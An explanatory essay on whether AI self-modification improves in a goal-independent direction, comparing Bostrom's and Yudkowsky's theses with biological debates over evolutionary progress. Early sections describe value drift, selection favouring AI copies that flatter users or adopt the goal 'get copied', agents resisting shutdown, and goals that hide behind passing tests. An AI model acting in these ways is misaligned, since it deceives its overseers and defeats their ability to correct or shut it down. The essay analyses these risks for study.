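# Does capability improvement have a direction independent of an agent's goals?

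## What the question asks

In self-modification, a computer system changes its own instructions, code, training or weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network), or designs its own successor. People who study advanced AI want to know where a long series of such changes would lead, which depends partly on what "better" means. A system that keeps only changes for the better might develop in the same direction whatever its goals, so researchers could predict something about it without knowing them. Or "better" might always mean better for some goal, in which case the direction would vary with the goal.

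Suppose two agents start from the same program, but one wants paperclips and the other wants mathematical proofs. Each rewrites itself a hundred times, drafting a new version each time and keeping it only if it seems better than the current one. The early rewrites would probably look alike, since both agents benefit from faster code and more reliable memory. By the ninetieth rewrite, the programs may be much less alike. The paperclip agent might have filled its storage with models of wire-bending machines and steel prices, while the proof agent might have deleted its camera software to make room for lemmas. If the agents swapped their finished programs but kept their own goals, each might do worse than it did at version thirty.

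Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave a formal version of nearly this case. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting program, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula that scores how well things are going. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the program alone. When it finds such a pair the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, the proof searcher included. A typical utility function is

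$$u(s, e) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\, r(t) + r(t+1) + \dots + r(T) \;\big|\; s, e \,\big]$$

$u$ is the total reward $r$ that the machine can expect between the present moment $t$ and the end of its life at $T$, given its own state $s$ and the state $e$ of its environment, where $\mu$ is the possibly unknown probability distribution over how the environment reacts. The value of leaving the program alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not accept a rewrite just because it offers a small gain. Schmidhuber proves that the rewrites it makes are globally optimal, but only relative to $u$, to the axioms and to what the machine can prove with the resources it has. The theorem does not specify the goal, so the rest of the construction is the same whether $r$ counts paperclips or proofs.

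### Capability, intelligence and goals

Capability here means how well a system can bring about outcomes across the tasks or goals that someone might give it. Intelligence is narrower. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", whether or not the ends are sensible. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner and so count as intelligent in this sense.

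A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it serves a final goal. Paperclips are the paperclip agent's final goal, and steel wire is an instrumental goal. If the agent could make paperclips without wire, it would stop wanting wire. Instrumental goals should change all the time as an agent learns.

Value drift is a change in a system's final goals, over time or over successive versions, that nobody chose. It can happen whether or not the agent has reasons to keep or change its goals. Suppose that at version 40 a copying error leads the paperclip agent to count staples as paperclips. Version 40 then judges version 41 by its output of both, and each later version judges its successor the same way. Each rewrite is an improvement by the standard of the version that made it, yet version 100 may produce fewer paperclips than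 version 39 did. A chain of improvements need not add up to an improvement if the standard changes. Bostrom remarks that humans often seem content to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. It holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...", so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He adds some weak constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. Minds that can modify themselves may also face what he calls dynamical constraints. For example, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

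That last constraint matters more here than in Bostrom's paper, where it gets one sentence. The thesis is about which pairings of intelligence and goal are possible, while self-modification moves an agent from one pairing to another. A pairing could be possible even if no self-modifying agent ever reaches it, or if any agent that does soon leaves it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, split the thesis into a weak and a strong form in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. The weak form is the claim that, for every tractable goal, at least one possible mind design pursues it. A goal is tractable if one could actually work out how to achieve it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself, and that combining the goal with high intelligence adds no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal.

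He argues for the strong form by imagining rich aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. Humans would have no special trouble planning how to make many of them. "How many paperclips would this plan yield?" and "Which plan yields more?" are ordinary factual questions, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer them just as well as someone doing it for the money. Some goals can't be achieved, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but paid humans couldn't achieve them either.

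In Yudkowsky's thesis, the difficulty of a goal covers only the search for outward actions that achieve it. He says it would contradict the thesis if an agent found it especially hard to ensure that it, or its successors, kept pursuing paperclips, while an agent with some other goal could easily preserve its own. The strong form, unlike the weak form, therefore implies that keeping a goal through all hundred rewrites should not be noticeably harder for the paperclip agent than for the proof agent.

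Readers often take "orthogonal" to mean that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes this from the weaker claim that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible. Bostrom notes that his thesis does not make it practically easy to give a machine a chosen goal, and Yudkowsky writes in his entry that the thesis claims only that at least one suitable agent exists among all possible designs. Neither version predicts what engineers, or a hundred rounds of self-modification, are likely to produce. Critics who hold that enough intelligence would itself change an agent's final goals are disputing more than a claim about likelihood.

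### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. We may therefore be able to predict some of what a highly capable agent would do, even if its final goals can be nearly anything. Both agents in the opening case, for example, want to keep running and could use more electricity.

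Bostrom hedges the thesis more than people who cite it usually do. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for intelligence of its own, and if intelligence takes up time or storage, the agent may prefer less of it. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. For technology, he uses the example of the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms. The looms made more cloth with less labour, but the weavers had good reasons to oppose them because the looms made their skills worthless. Bostrom concludes that we have to judge whether technology is "better" by a specified agent's final values. This is a large concession from the thesis's best-known defender, because technology is one of the areas where improvement looks most objective.

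### Three meanings of a direction of improvement

The phrase "a direction of improvement" can refer to any of three things, and arguments about self-improving AI often slide between them.

*Goal-relative improvement* is a change that makes a system better at achieving one particular goal. The Gödel machine is designed to make only improvements of this kind.

A *goal-neutral improvement* is a change that counts as better for every goal, or nearly every goal. The definition allows exceptions because some agents could have unusual goals, such as Bostrom's example of a mind that wants to be stupid, which would count faster thinking as a loss.

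*Improvement under selection* is a change that spreads because people or other programs more often copy, fund or keep the systems that have it. It requires no judgement by the system itself.

To see how they can differ, suppose a company runs many slightly different copies of the agent from the opening case and every month renews the copies whose customers are happiest. Here is how four invented changes might fare.

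| Change to the program | For making paperclips | For finding proofs | Under monthly renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run arithmetic twice as fast at no cost | Better | Better | Spreads if customers notice |
| Delete the proof library to store factory plans | Better | Worse | Spreads where customers buy paperclips |
| Spend working hours on flattering reports | Worse | Worse | Spreads |
| Replace the final goal with "get copied" | Probably worse | Probably worse | Spreads if it wins renewals |

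If all improvement were like the second row, self-modification would have no common direction across goals. Someone who knew only that an agent had improved itself a hundred times could conclude just that it had become better at achieving whatever it wanted. The orthogonality thesis would be unaffected, but the instrumental convergence thesis would be much weaker, because "cognitive enhancement" would mean a different change for each goal.

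The first row supports a shared direction. If enough changes are like it, agents with different goals will improve in the same ways for a while, and an observer can predict their means (faster code, more hardware) without knowing their ends. This account fits both of Bostrom's theses and seems to be roughly what he has in mind. The question is then how far agents can improve in the same ways before most changes involve trade-offs like the deleted library.

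In the last row, the goals themselves change. If selection sets the direction, the weak form of orthogonality still holds because a faithful paperclip agent is possible, though after enough months there may be none left among the company's copies. The strong form is easier to challenge. A commenter on the Arbital page imagines the same process inside a single mind, where a powerful agent contains many internal processes, some of them good mainly at multiplying themselves, and must keep working to suppress them. An agent with simple values might avoid that work by letting its character shift with the competition. Staying faithful to a goal would then take extra effort, which the strong form denies.

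Selection has no fixed direction either, because the traits that spread depend on who or what does the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich respond to the argument that competition among AI systems will favour selfish ones. They hold that this follows only when selection is blind, and point out that breeders have used selection to make many dogs meek and obedient and a few breeds vicious. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the surroundings do the selecting.

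They disagree about how reassuring the breeder scenario is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders of complex AI can test only outward behaviour, which leaves room for rare catastrophic failures. This matters particularly for final goals, because an agent that wants paperclips and an agent that makes paperclips in order to be copied could pass the same tests. Boudry and Friederich answer a related worry about deception by arguing that an agent which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That seems right about deliberate hiding, but it does not cover a goal that arises by accident and happens to test well.

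An agent may resist shutdown because staying on serves its goal, or because selection favoured ancestors that resisted and so left more copies. In the first case survival is only a means that agents with different goals share, whereas selection may make it an end in itself. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry finds it strange that people worried about AI rely so heavily on the first explanation, which in his view "rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled", when selection is proven to produce selfish creatures.

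### Why compare with evolution

Biology offers the longest record of repeated improvement without a designer. Francisco Ayala's *Darwin's greatest discovery* (2007) explains that natural selection accounts for the adaptive features of organisms by natural processes alone, so one can ask whether unguided lineages went the same way. Biologists dispute whether the record shows progress; *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, a paper on animal nervous systems, calls the major changes it describes "cumulative but not progressive". The comparison can also mislead. Natural selection has no foresight, whereas the agent in the opening case can compare two drafts before it runs either, and can jump to a design that no series of small useful steps would reach. Boudry and Friederich expect that an AI in charge of its own redesign would select with foresight, no more blindly than a human breeder. AI systems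 can also pass on what they have learned, which organisms generally cannot, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* notes. And a lineage of finches has no goal by which it accepts or rejects a mutation. Fitness, the expected rate at which a type leaves descendants in a given environment, is a standard that biologists apply from outside, and it changes when the environment does. Evolution is thus a closer model for the company's renewed copies than for the lone agent and its hundred drafts, though it fits the lone agent better the less that agent can foresee what its own changes will do.

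## What biologists have meant by progress

Charles Darwin was uneasy about ranking organisms. In the margin of his copy of Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* (1844), which described life as rising from simple forms to humans, he reminded himself never to use the words "higher" and "lower". But he went on using them, and in the last paragraph of *On the Origin of Species* (1859) he called "the production of the higher animals" the most exalted thing we can conceive of. About twenty years earlier, he had asked in a private notebook whether a species that changes also progresses. He answered that the simplest forms "cannot help becoming more complicated" (quoted in Shanahan 2004, *Is Evolution Progressive?*).

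In the *Origin*, Darwin also argued that recent species must be higher than ancient ones in a narrower sense, because each new species had some advantage over the forms it displaced. He expected living animals to win if they could be made to compete with those of the Eocene, roughly 40 million years ago, though he saw no way to test this. Competitive success is a different standard from complexity, since a parasite that has lost its eyes and most of its gut might well beat a more complicated rival.

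### Direction and improvement

The geneticist Francisco Ayala divided claims of progress into two parts, as CARTA, a research centre on human origins, explains in *Human Evolution and Progress*. The descriptive part is that change has gone in some direction, and the evaluative part is that the change is an improvement. Fossils can settle the descriptive part but not the evaluative one, because nothing in a series of skulls shows that large is better than small. Caruana (2002) makes the same distinction in *Science and Progress* with an example from physics. Entropy, a measure of disorder, always increases in a closed system, so the change has a clear direction, but few people would call it progress.

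McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, argues that nature can't supply the standard for progress. Like the philosopher David Hume, he holds that no judgement of better or worse follows logically from facts alone. He adds that even if we discovered that nature valued complexity, we could go on valuing simplicity. McShea does allow us to say that nature "values" whatever evolution tends to promote, as long as we remember that this is a metaphor. He quotes the British biologist Julian Huxley, one of the strongest advocates of evolutionary progress, who conceded in 1936 that any purpose we find in evolution "is only an apparent purpose".

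De Cesare (2026), in *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, disagrees in part. She argues that a specific kind of value, "organic value", lets us speak meaningfully of improvements in living things. This seems defensible for a single adaptation. A heart that pumps blood with less effort is a better heart, whatever anyone thinks of the animal it belongs to. But that standard depends on what hearts do for the animals that have them. De Cesare is much more tentative about a standard for life as a whole, for which her candidate is evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful new variants.

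Ayala's other distinctions concern how much progress someone is claiming. Suppose that five successive species in one lineage had brains of 400, 450, 430, 520 and 600 cubic centimetres, and that bigger is better. The lineage has made *net* progress, because later species do better on the whole, but not *uniform* progress, because the third species had a smaller brain than the second. The progress is *particular* if only this lineage shows it and *general* if every lineage under discussion does. Uniform general progress is a very strong claim, because a decrease in brain size from one species to the next in any lineage would refute it. Net particular progress is such a weak claim that we can find some examples by almost any standard, and Ayala holds only that this kind of progress has occurred by many criteria.

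*The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress* (Desmond, 2021) adds that people often leave out which statistic they mean and whether the trend had to happen. The statistic matters because the largest brain size on Earth can increase when a single lineage changes, while the average hardly moves. As for whether a trend had to happen, body size has increased since life began, but a law of progress would imply that it would increase again if life started over under slightly different conditions, with asteroids arriving at other times. So "evolution progresses" has no definite truth value until someone specifies a feature, which end of its scale is better, a statistic, a set of lineages, and whether the claim covers only the actual history of life.

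### The proposed standards

In *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), Huxley measured progress by greater control over the environment and greater independence from it. A mammal can stay active on a cold night that would stop a lizard, and a beaver can build the pond it needs. But Caruana points out that bacteria can make all their own components and get their energy from inorganic compounds, whereas humans have to eat other organisms. Humans have more control than these bacteria but less independence, so ranking them requires a decision about how much each criterion counts. Huxley might have replied that he meant independence from physical conditions such as heat and cold, but that doesn't help much, since bacteria also live in the superheated water around vents on the ocean floor.

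The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson doubted that there was a single standard of progress. In *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949) he worked through many, including dominance, adaptability, complexity and control over the environment, and found that they ranked organisms differently. He did think that life has a general tendency to expand into the spaces open to it, including spaces that its own expansion creates. This standard measures the number of kinds of organism and the total mass of living matter. Caruana explains it with Huxley's image of a barrel filled with apples, then pebbles, then sand, then water, and adds that the barrel should be stretchy because new species make room for others.

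Caruana objects that more living matter is not always better, citing human overpopulation. Simpson could reasonably answer that Caruana is judging life by human interests. I think a more serious limitation is that life as a whole could keep expanding for a billion years without any lineage becoming better at anything.

Complexity is probably the most popular standard, but it is hard to define. The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed in 1961 to order organisms by the amount of information in their genes. But genome size is a poor guide to bodily complexity, since species that look about equally complex can have very different amounts of DNA, much of it repetitive. McShea uses something easier to count, the number of levels of parts within wholes. A bacterium has fewer levels than a multicellular animal, and a colony of such animals has one more than a single animal. He complains that people show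 that this measure has increased and then announce that humans have reached a new level because we have language, which has no obvious connection to parts and wholes.

Even a good measure of complexity doesn't explain why more of it should be better. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that the parts of organisms tend to become more different from one another when selection is absent, because accidents accumulate. Complexity can therefore increase without helping the organism. Organisms can also benefit from becoming simpler. Ruse (2012), in *Science and Values*, gives the example of animals in dark caves, where eyes are useless and easily become irritated, so selection removes them.

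Ayala put most weight on the ability to obtain and process information about the environment, which he thought humans had to the highest degree. Critics reply that humans have chosen a criterion on which humans rank highest. Large brains also need a steady supply of rich food, and the palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski told Ruse that running fast in a herd while being stupid was "a very good adaptation for survival". Desmond notes that if unchanging environments became more common, selection would disfavor information processing. These objections count against the claim that better information processing is an improvement for nearly every organism, but they don't refute Ayala, who claimed only net progress in particular lineages.

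### Dawkins and arms races

The British biologist Richard Dawkins wanted a standard of progress that did not rank humans highest by definition. In *Human chauvinism* (1997), a review of the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's book *Full House*, he proposed defining progress as the accumulation of features that serve a lineage's way of life, whatever that is. By this standard, moles can progress by burrowing better, eagles by seeing more sharply, and tapeworms by becoming better suited to life as parasites.

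Dawkins was less even-handed in an earlier book, *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), which Ruse quotes. There he compared animals by encephalisation quotient, a measure of brain size that allows for the brain needed to run the body. Humans score 7 and hippos 0.3. Dawkins granted that this might not make humans 23 times as clever as hippos, but he thought the comparison was informative.

Dawkins explains the accumulation of useful features mainly by arms races. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes how they work. Suppose some foxes are born slightly faster. They catch more rabbits, so slow rabbits leave fewer offspring than before, and over the generations rabbits get faster. Slow foxes then go hungry, and foxes get faster in turn. A thick coat that helps in one millennium may be a burden in another, because the climate changes independently of an animal's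 adaptations. Predators and prey, however, adapt to each other, so each side can keep facing the same kind of problem in a harder form.

The two sides in an arms race need not be equally matched. A rabbit that loses the race loses its life, while a fox loses only its dinner, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle. They think arms races may also help explain why birds that cuckoos exploit are so good at spotting cuckoo eggs but so bad at spotting cuckoo chicks.

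After a long evolutionary race between foxes and rabbits, both may run much faster than their ancestors did, while the foxes still catch about the same share of the rabbits. This helps make some sense of Darwin's imagined contest between modern and Eocene species, since a modern fox would probably do well against rabbits from much earlier in the race. But the race gives no reason to expect the fox to be better than its ancestors at resisting parasites or surviving a drought.

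Dawkins and Krebs do not suggest that most evolutionary change comes from arms races, and they expect competing species to diverge more often than to escalate. A race can end when one side dies out, or when one side reaches an optimum and so keeps the other from reaching its own. Both sides may settle at a shared local optimum, as flowers and bees seem to have done, or the race may cycle. Dawkins and Krebs add, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008), that a runaway race "might eventually hasten extinction of the lineage". So a lineage could improve step by step, in Dawkins's sense, and still do badly.

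### Whether to keep the idea

Gould wanted to drop the idea of progress altogether. In 1988 he called it "a noxious, culturally embedded, untestable, nonoperational, intractable idea" and proposed replacing it with an operational notion of directionality, one that researchers can measure. A palaeontologist would choose a feature such as body size, chart how it varied across lineages at different times, and check whether the distribution shifted. The answer should not depend on whether the palaeontologist thinks being large is good or bad.

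He also had an argument from the theory of selection. As Desmond reports it, selection only adapts organisms to their local environments, and over geological time those environments change more or less at random, as seas advance and retreat and the weather cools and warms. Lineages that track them should wander too. A woolly mammoth was better suited to the cold than an elephant is, but Gould denied that this made it a "generally superior elephant". (He had a separate, statistical explanation for rising complexity, which starts from the fact that life began near the lower limit.)

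Arms races are a fair reply to part of this argument, because a rabbit's environment includes foxes, and foxes do not change at random with respect to rabbits. Gould could answer that arms races end, and that gains in one don't add to gains in another. Desmond instead replies that some environmental change has a pattern, and that organisms can adapt to the pattern. Migratory birds, for example, are adapted to the cycle of the seasons, which no single season could explain. He argues that this kind of selection favours a long-run trend toward species that better exploit variation in their surroundings. But he agrees with Gould that selection gives no grounds for expecting Dawkins's kind of progress across evolution as a whole, since the organisms it favours are better only relative to an environment, and environments change.

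The philosopher and historian Michael Ruse asked why biologists had believed in progress. Darwin's grandfather Erasmus, an early evolutionist, compared the improvement of living things with "the progressive increase of the wisdom and happiness" of the world's inhabitants. By the late twentieth century, Ruse could find no trace of the idea in the leading professional journals. One possible explanation was that scientific standards had driven out social values, and another was that biologists had lost faith in social progress and therefore in biological progress. Neither fitted well, because he kept finding eminent biologists who still believed in biological progress, though they expressed the belief mostly in popular books, lectures and museum displays.

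Simpson's letters suggested a third explanation to Ruse. Simpson worried about whether other scientists would take his field seriously, and he left progress out of his professional books of 1944 and 1953 but filled his popular book of 1949 with it. Ruse concludes that biologists removed the idea from their technical work largely to secure their standing as professionals. This is good evidence about why people believed in progress and why they stopped mentioning it, but weak evidence about whether progress occurred. Opponents of the idea could also have motives other than the biological evidence, since Ruse reports that Gould opposed it partly because people had used it to rank human races.

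In *Evolutionary Progress* (2012), the philosopher Timothy Shanahan argues that careful definitions of "direction" and "improvement" resolve much of the dispute, though not all of it, and leave room for a moderate form of progress that meets scientific standards of objectivity. He accepts that every supposed example of progress has a counterexample, such as a lineage that has barely changed in millions of years or one that has become simpler. These counterexamples rule out uniform general progress, but not net progress in particular lineages. Shanahan also seems to reject the idea that evolution is heading anywhere, since he subtitled *Response from Shanahan* (2001) "Evolution is Opportunistic, Not Directional". In it he repeats his view that the debate "might have been all right once, but it has gone on too long".

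If the moderate position is just measured change plus a stated standard, Gould might ask why anyone still needs the word "progress". McShea similarly suspects that people choose "success" over "trend" because it sounds positive. But "trend" leaves out whether a change improved function. An eye that forms a sharper image is better at seeing, and a biologist who recorded only that its lens had changed shape would miss why it spread.

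### One direction or many

Gould's directionality and the various measures of complexity only describe change, so they are not yet standards of improvement in any of the three senses. Darwin's idea that later species are higher because they outcompeted earlier ones describes improvement under selection. Simpson's expansion of life results from many such competitive successes and the new living space they create, but it doesn't rank the successful species.

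Huxley's control, Ayala's information processing and De Cesare's evolvability are the closest that biologists come to goal-neutral improvement, if we treat an organism's way of life as its goal. Each would help organisms that live in very different ways, much as Bostrom expects intelligence and resources to help agents with very different goals. They also have the same kind of exception, which arises when the benefits no longer outweigh the drawbacks, as with the cave animal's eyes or the sea squirt's brain. Dawkins came close to claiming this kind of improvement in a 1989 talk that Ruse quotes. He compared the evolution of brains to that of software, where an advance makes computing more efficient and also makes further advances possible. We would need the fossil record to tell whether many changes in the history of life were like that.

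Dawkins's main standard has the form of goal-relative improvement, although selection produces it. This progress is real and often measurable, but each lineage has its own scale, and that scale can change. Whales descend from animals that walked on land, an ability whales have lost. Each generation may still have been well suited to how it lived at the time, just as each version of the paperclip agent approved of its successor after staples had become part of its goal. Attfield's (2016) *Progress and directionality in science, the humanities, society and evolution* suggests that the history of life may have had many directions at once, which is what Dawkins's standard would lead us to expect. Foxes and rabbits can each get better at their own way of life for a million years, but we couldn't use either change to predict the direction of a third lineage.

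## Trends and convergence in the history of life

For its first three billion years, life on Earth consisted almost entirely of single cells. Some organisms alive now are vastly larger and have many more kinds of parts, so the maximum for each has risen. But both maximums could have risen a long way even if no lineage tended to increase in either respect.

Stephen Jay Gould based much of his case against progress in evolution on the simplicity of the first organisms. In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), he argues that chemistry and physics made them about as simple as a living thing can be. He calls this limit the "left wall", picturing a graph on which complexity increases to the right. A lineage that starts beside the wall has almost no room to become simpler, so if it changes much it has to become more complex. More complex lineages can become simpler again, but then they only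 join the many simple organisms already there. Average and maximum complexity both rise, while the most common kind of organism is still a bacterium. Gould thought bacteria were life's great success, since they live in more environments and use a wider range of chemistry than any other group.

For example, a lineage starts with a complexity of 1, the lowest possible value. At each step, its complexity rises or falls by one with equal chance, except that at 1 it either stays the same or rises. Many such lineages spread out as follows.

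| Steps taken | Share at 1 | Share at 2 | Share at 3 | Share at 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2 |

The average doubles in three steps, although no lineage above 1 is more likely to rise than to fall. If $X_n$ is the complexity of a lineage after $n$ steps, the expected change at the next step is

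$$\mathbb{E}[X_{n+1}] - \mathbb{E}[X_n] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(X_n = 1)$$

so the whole increase comes from lineages that are at the floor. As fewer of them remain there, the rise slows down. The average is about 8.5 after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. The example doesn't match Gould's picture in every way, because only 8 per cent of lineages are still at 1 after 100 steps, whereas bacteria have stayed overwhelmingly common. Moves to the right must have been much rarer than in the example, and Gould does describe them as "rare and episodic".

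### Passive and driven trends

A rise of this kind is a passive trend, meaning it comes from random spread away from a lower limit. In a driven trend, a bias toward increase acts across a whole group of lineages. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, simulated both kinds with lineages that could become more or less complex, split in two or die out. Average complexity rose in both cases, so we can't identify the kind of trend from a rising average alone.

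The minimum complexity is sometimes more useful. If even the simplest members of a growing group become more complex, something is probably pushing the whole group toward greater complexity. A stable minimum is less conclusive, since a weak bias toward complexity can still leave a few lineages near the minimum.

A more direct test compares ancestors with their descendants, using pairs that are well away from the floor. Increases should outnumber decreases in a driven trend but be about as common in a passive one. Palaeontologists can rarely identify a true ancestor, so they often compare older and younger species from the same genus (a group of closely related species) instead. The same test would suit self-modifying programs, which keep records of their ancestors. If a family of programs started out barely able to do anything, its average ability could rise by spread alone, so we would need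 to know whether programs that were already good tended to produce better ones.

The last test uses subclades, the smaller branches within the group. In a passive trend, the whole group has a lopsided distribution, with most species near the floor and a long tail to the right. If a subclade's species are all in the tail, the floor doesn't affect them, so the subclade's distribution should be roughly symmetrical. If it is lopsided too, the trend is probably driven. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* refines this test by calculating how much of the lopsidedness lies within subclades and how much between them.

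McShea reviewed the evidence on animals and found different trends in different features. In free-living aquatic arthropods (the group that includes crabs and trilobites), the number of distinct types of leg rose for roughly the first half of their history and then levelled off. The minimum also rose for a while, which suggests a driven trend. The bones of a mammal's spine differ from one another much more than those of a fish's spine. But the minimum variation stayed at the fish level, and descendants were no more likely than ancestors to have the more varied spine, which suggests a passive trend. Corals formed colonies less often over time, so by one measure their complexity declined. McShea's conclusion was "an emphatic agnosticism", partly because researchers may have picked groups in which they already expected an increase.

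Two later papers report different kinds of trend. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* found that the evolution of the spine in mammals and their extinct relatives fits better with a series of jumps from one level of complexity to another, and that neither a random walk nor a long, steady push could explain it. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* reports a driven trend in bacteria, which Gould thought had not grown more complex, though the trend is in their DNA sequences, not their bodies.

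Even a clear driven trend in complexity would not be a trend in capability, because McShea counts different parts and interactions whether or not they do anything. By this measure, a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. He chose this definition deliberately, because if we count only useful complexity, we can't discover whether complexity is useful.

### Body size

Body size is easier to measure than complexity. Cope's rule, named after the nineteenth-century American palaeontologist Edward Drinker Cope, holds that lineages tend to evolve larger bodies. Stanford News (2015) reported that corals and dinosaurs seem to follow the rule, while birds and insects do not.

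*Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015), by Noel Heim and colleagues, is the largest test so far. It uses body sizes for 17,208 genera of marine animals from the past 542 million years, many of them worked out from drawings and photographs in a 50-volume reference work. According to Stanford's Bio-X institute, the sample includes nearly three-quarters of all marine genera in the fossil record. Average volume across genera grew 150-fold. The maximum grew more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum shrank by less than a factor of ten.

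The minimum didn't rise, so McShea's first test leaves both explanations open. But Heim and colleagues found that random drift from a small starting size could not explain the pattern. Most of the increase came from some classes (large groups such as the snails) diversifying more than others. Suppose an ocean has ten genera with a volume of 1 and ten with a volume of 100, for an average of 50.5. If the large animals branch into ninety genera while the small ones stay at ten, the average rises to about 90, although no lineage has grown.

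Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, counts this as an "active" trend and notes that McShea's definition of a driven trend excludes it. The trend is not passive spread, but neither is it a push on every lineage. It is weak evidence that being large was an advantage, because the classes that diversified may have done so for some other reason and happened to have large bodies, an effect Jablonski calls hitchhiking. On land, he thinks passive spread best explains the rise in the average size of mammals, whose most common size today is still only about 100 grams.

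Several thorough studies have found no overall trend:

- Farina, Godoy and colleagues (2023), in *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations*, measured 795 kinds of turtle, living and extinct. They found no general direction, even with models that let the trend differ between branches. Habitat made a clear difference, with land and sea turtles varying more over time than freshwater ones.
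- Stockdale and Benton (2021), in *Environmental drivers of body size evolution in crocodile-line archosaurs*, found that a model with a directional trend did no better than a random walk for crocodiles and their extinct relatives. Larger bodies went with warmer climates.
- Liow and Taylor (2019), in *Cope's Rule in a modular organism*, studied 1,169 species of bryozoans, small sea animals that live in colonies of repeated units. The size of the units showed no overall change in 150 million years.

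In the most instructive case, the bryozoans, younger species within a genus often had larger units than older ones, but Liow and Taylor found no such tendency in the group as a whole. This could happen if new genera tended to start small or if genera with large units died out sooner. A group's average, whether flat or rising, is therefore not enough to prove whether something was driving an increase.

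Horses stayed between about 10 and 50 kilograms for their first 35 million years, after which some lineages grew larger, some stayed the same size and some shrank. They used to be the textbook example of Cope's rule, which holds that lineages tend to evolve larger bodies. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had survived instead of the ancestors of modern horses, the family would be a poor example of the rule.

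*Ecological determinants of Cope's rule and its inverse* (Roy, Brännström and Dieckmann, 2024) offers an explanation for such mixed results. Selection acted in every run of its simulated food webs, but the direction depended on ecological conditions. In these webs, a larger animal can eat smaller ones, but large species have fewer individuals and so die out more easily. When the risk of extinction was low and species interfered little with each other, they mostly evolved larger bodies until the web became stable. When the risk was higher, the top predators evolved larger bodies until they died out, and smaller species then evolved larger bodies and replaced them. When competitors interfered strongly, lineages repeatedly evolved smaller bodies.

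### Arms races and extinction

Gould liked to compare evolution to a drunk who staggers along a pavement with a wall on one side and eventually ends up in the street. In a 1999 essay in *The New Yorker*, the journalist Robert Wright argued that Gould had left out the main reason to expect the walk to be biased, which is arms races between species. For example, the bombardier beetle mixes chemicals from separate compartments into a scalding spray when attacked. Skunks and one species of mouse have evolved ways of making it spray harmlessly before they eat it. Once some species become more complex, even if only by chance, the species around them have to cope with that. Wright concluded that complexity leads to more complexity, so lineages far from the wall should gain it more often than they lose it.

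Wright's best fossil evidence comes from the brain researcher Harry Jerison. In North America, the brains of meat-eating mammals grew relative to their bodies over tens of millions of years, and so did those of the plant-eaters they hunted. The brains of comparable plant-eaters in South America hardly grew. South America had huge flightless predatory birds and meat-eating relatives of the marsupials, so Wright overstates the contrast when he writes that these plant-eaters "faced no predators". The comparison suggests that some kinds of predator favour larger brains, but it covers only two continents, which differed in many other ways.

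It also doesn't follow that the best reply to a complex enemy is to become more complex. A tapeworm has to survive inside an animal with an immune system, and it does this with about 400 neurons or fewer. Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell (2020), in *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small*, point out that some much smaller flatworms that live freely have ten times as many. They argue that shrinking and losing parts are at least as common among animals as the opposite. (They also spoil one of Bostrom's examples. Adults of the sea squirt *Ciona* have more neurons than their swimming larvae, so settling down is not a simple loss of brain.)

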